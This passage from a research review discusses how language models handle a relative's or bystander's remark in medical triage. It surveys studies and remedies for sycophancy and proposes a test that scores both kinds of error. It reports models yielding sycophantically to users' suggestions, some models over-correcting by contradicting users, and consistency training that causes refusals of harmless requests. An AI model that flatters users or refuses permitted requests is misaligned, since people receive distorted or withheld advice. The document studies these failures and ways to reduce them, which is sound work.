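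Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce only blanket scepticism, but their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are more encouraging. The source's influence fell by 0.24 when its statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid. For GPT-5.4, a checklist naming the exact errors lowered the source's influence by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. The checklist's effect was selective, though imperfect, and the researchers had to know the errors in advance to write it.

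Some debiasing instructions make judgment worse. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on several kinds of bias. Instructions against bias greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option. But on judgment problems, which included anchoring, the instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent, where accuracy meant giving the same answer as without the biasing detail.

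The difference may arise because the order of options never carries information, so a model can safely ignore it. Earlier figures and similar cases are sometimes informative, and a general warning doesn't tell the model how much of their influence to remove. A relative's remark can also be informative, so a general warning doesn't tell the model how much to discount it either.

### Judging the facts first

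Instead of asking a model to imagine that it hasn't read a remark, a developer can remove the remark. Christian and Mazor let models do this by sending an edited prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. For a triage question the procedure would be:

1. Remove the sister's verdict and keep the symptoms.
2. Have a fresh copy estimate the risk from what remains.
3. Give the model that estimate along with the sister's remark.
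4. Have it revise the estimate and explain the change to the user.

The copy has to be a fresh one that hasn't seen the original prompt. In a related test on loans, promotions and similar decisions, the researchers gave the models a version of the case without the person's race and gender and told them to consider only that version. Because the original was still in the conversation, the models' answers were further from those of a copy that had never seen the person's race and gender than if the researchers had given them only the original.

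When GPT-4.1 was shown a real uninformed copy's answer, it followed that answer in 79 percent of the disputes, more often when the answer favoured the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent). Some sycophancy therefore remained, but it was easy to see because both answers were recorded. Without help, the models rarely used the procedure for disputes, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed, so the researchers wrote the edited prompts themselves.

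In these experiments, the copy's answer was the right final answer because race, gender and the user's side of a dispute were irrelevant by design. A bystander's remark may be relevant, so in the last step the model has to decide how much the remark should change its answer. Nobody seems to have tested that step with relatives' remarks. A good answer might read, "Your symptoms alone suggest about a 20 percent chance of something urgent. Your sister hasn't examined the leg, so her view lowers that only slightly, and you should still get it checked today." The user could then correct the model if the sister had examined the leg.

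The edit also has to separate other people's verdicts from their observations. If the user writes, "My sister says it's nothing, though the leg feels hot to her," the model should still be told that the leg feels hot when it makes its first assessment. Because Kumaran and colleagues found that models are reluctant to change answers they recognize as their own, it may help to present that first assessment as someone else's. Otherwise the model might dismiss the mother's alarm to stay consistent.

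### Reversing the remark

A cheaper method leaves the remark in place and asks what the model would have answered if the speaker had said the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used this idea both to measure sycophancy and to reduce it. They asked 500 debatable questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a sentence suggesting either yes or no. Their score is

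*S* = log₁₀ [P(yes | "yes" suggested) / P(yes | "no" suggested)],

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the suggestion made no difference, and 0.30 means the model said yes twice as often when the user suggested it. A negative score means the model tended to contradict the user.

The remedy has the model answer five questions in order. What is its answer, given the user's suggestion? What would it answer if the user had suggested the opposite? Which side does general knowledge support? What would it answer if it ignored the suggestion? What is its final answer? The prompt includes ten worked examples.

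The table shows the scores when the user sounded certain. The scores without the remedy are averages of the published results for different sentence forms.

| Model | Without the remedy | With the five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

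The five questions worked well for most models. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was much less reliable and made Llama more sycophantic. Claude Haiku already tended to contradict confident users, and the remedy didn't fix that. It scored −0.37 and said yes less than half as often when the user suggested yes as when the user suggested no. A model like this might tell people to go to hospital because a relative was calm.

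A model that ignored all input would also score 0, so Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether Claude Sonnet still responded to evidence. With the remedy, its answers still moved in the right direction, as it agreed with a claim about 42 percent of the time with no evidence in the prompt, 57 to 59 percent with supporting evidence and 28 to 32 percent with opposing evidence. But debatable questions have no agreed answer, so the test can't show whether the answers moved far enough.

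The fourth question would also need changing for medical use. Telling a model to ignore the suggestion is reasonable when the speaker has no special knowledge, but not when the speaker is the child's mother.

### Asking what the bystander saw

A model often can't weigh a remark properly because the prompt leaves out what the remark was based on. If the sister is a nurse who has compared both calves, her reassurance might have a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which would lower the chance of an emergency from 20 to about 5 percent. What she observed could also raise the chance, for example if she thought it was nothing but had noticed that the leg was red and hot.

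In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction telling models to ask questions before giving advice. Three models each handled four invented patients. One patient opened with "leg sore maybe pulled it" and later mentioned swelling in one calf after a long ride. Without the instruction, all three models suggested treatment for a strained muscle before asking this patient about the risk of a clot. Across all four patients, the models gave home-care advice in 9 of 12 first replies without the instruction and in none with it.

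The instruction was less effective at getting models to ask the right questions. In one case, a patient who blamed vomiting on food poisoning had skipped an insulin dose. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, and only one did with it. The researchers ran each combination once, so this is a demonstration rather than a reliable estimate of the rate. None of the suggested questions were about a bystander. A developer could add "Did she examine you?", "What did she notice?" and "Has anything changed since?"

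A frightened or exhausted user may close the chat before answering a model's questions, so when the symptoms already warrant urgent care, the model should recommend it before its questions.

### Training on paired prompts

Prompts and procedures have to be repeated in every conversation, whereas training changes the model itself. *Consistency training* uses paired prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain question, added a sentence saying the user preferred a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer to the longer prompt. The table shows how often the models avoided the user's wrong answer, and their accuracy on the same set of exam questions when the prompt contained no user opinion.

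| Model | Avoided the wrong answer, before and after | Accuracy without an opinion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

A second version, which trained the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts, gave similar results. It matters that the model supplies its own target answers. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent when the researchers trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

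This method trains for pressure independence, meaning that a remark should not change the model's answer, but it doesn't train the model to respond to evidence. The user's preferred answer was wrong in every training pair, so the model never saw a case where it should have given the user's view weight. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much.

The method had similar results against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to fulfil harmful requests. On one test, their success rate against Gemini fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But on another test, Gemini answered only 73.1 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1 percent.

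A developer who trained a model this way on relatives' remarks would therefore have to choose the pairs carefully. The answer should stay the same when a friend who hasn't seen the leg says "it's nothing", but change when the mother reports that the child isn't acting normally. Atwell and colleagues' fine-tuning, which used Bayes' rule to set or select the target answers, is closer to teaching a model this distinction than training it to keep its answer the same.

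### Training on good and bad advice

The earlier paper *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compared training models only on examples of resisting bad arguments, only on examples of accepting good ones, and on an equal mix. To create the examples, the researchers had two models discuss trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn, which made a branching tree of possible conversations. A reply scored well if it was correct or led to correct answers later, and the researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

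They then tested the models on conversations in which half the arguments were right and half were wrong.

| Training | Mistral 7B: resisted wrong | Mistral 7B: accepted right | Llama 3.1 70B: resisted wrong | Llama 3.1 70B: accepted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
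| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training Mistral only to resist arguments made it much better at rejecting wrong ones, but it also rejected most of the right ones. The same training made Llama worse at both rejecting wrong arguments and accepting right ones, partly because some of the trained versions refused to answer. Balanced training gave the best overall result for both models.

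When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original Llama's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent. The accuracy of the version trained only to resist hardly changed, from 43.9 to 43.5 percent, but it was much lower to begin with, so a test of stability alone would have missed the loss. The balanced version stayed at about 73 percent.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that, after balanced training, the probabilities a smaller Llama model assigned to the two competing answers were enough to predict 95.9 percent of its decisions to switch or stay. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to judge claims, which is useful for trivia, but not necessarily to judge speakers. A model can't use general knowledge to decide whether a particular child is behaving oddly today, so it has to consider who noticed and how well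 they know the child.

### A test that scores both errors

The friend and mother example isn't enough for a test, because a model that tells everyone to see a doctor the same day would get both cases right. A better test needs reassurance and alarm, each from both reliable and unreliable sources.

Suppose the prompt describes two people's records. One is a nurse who raises the alarm in 90 percent of emergencies and 10 percent of harmless cases, and reassures in the rest. The other is a neighbour who raises the alarm in 55 percent of emergencies and 45 percent of harmless cases. With a threshold of 15 percent, the right answers are:

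| Chance from the facts | Remark | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nurse reassures | 0.11 | 2.7% | Can wait |
| 20% | Neighbour reassures | 0.82 | 17.0% | Today |
| 10% | Nurse raises the alarm | 9 | 50.0% | Today |
| 10% | Neighbour raises the alarm | 1.22 | 12.0% | Can wait |

A model gets two of the four right if it follows everyone, ignores everyone, always says "today" or always says "can wait". Only a model that takes account of the source gets all four right.

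The test should report separately how often the model changes its advice when it shouldn't and how often it fails to change it when it should. An overall score should penalize a missed emergency more than an unnecessary visit.

If the test also asks for probabilities, the researcher can divide the change in the model's log odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A result of 1 means the model gave the remark the correct weight, 0 means it ignored the remark, and a negative number means its estimate moved the wrong way. This works better for the nurse than for the neighbour, whose remarks should move the estimate so little that ordinary variation between runs could hide the change.

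Real users don't supply such records, so a second version should describe the same people in ordinary language, such as "a nurse who felt both calves" or "my neighbour, who worries about everything". A model that passes only the first version can use a reliability figure but can't estimate one from a description.

Several existing tests include some of these parts. Kumaran and colleagues come closest on the mathematics. They state how accurate the advice is, give advice in both directions and compare the results with a Bayesian standard, but their questions are about latitudes rather than risk. Zhang and colleagues vary the sources' records and test recent models, but they measure which account a model chooses and don't ask for a risk estimate. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues count both kinds of error but don't vary the speaker's reliability. Kawada and Kellis separately measure how often models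 adopt correct and incorrect suggestions.

The closest medical test is by Lopez and colleagues. Clinicians gave models good and bad advice about real hospital cases. The test counts both errors, but the speaker is always a clinician, and the models aren't told how often that clinician is right. Adding relatives to those cases, and describing what each one saw, would bring it close to the test described here.
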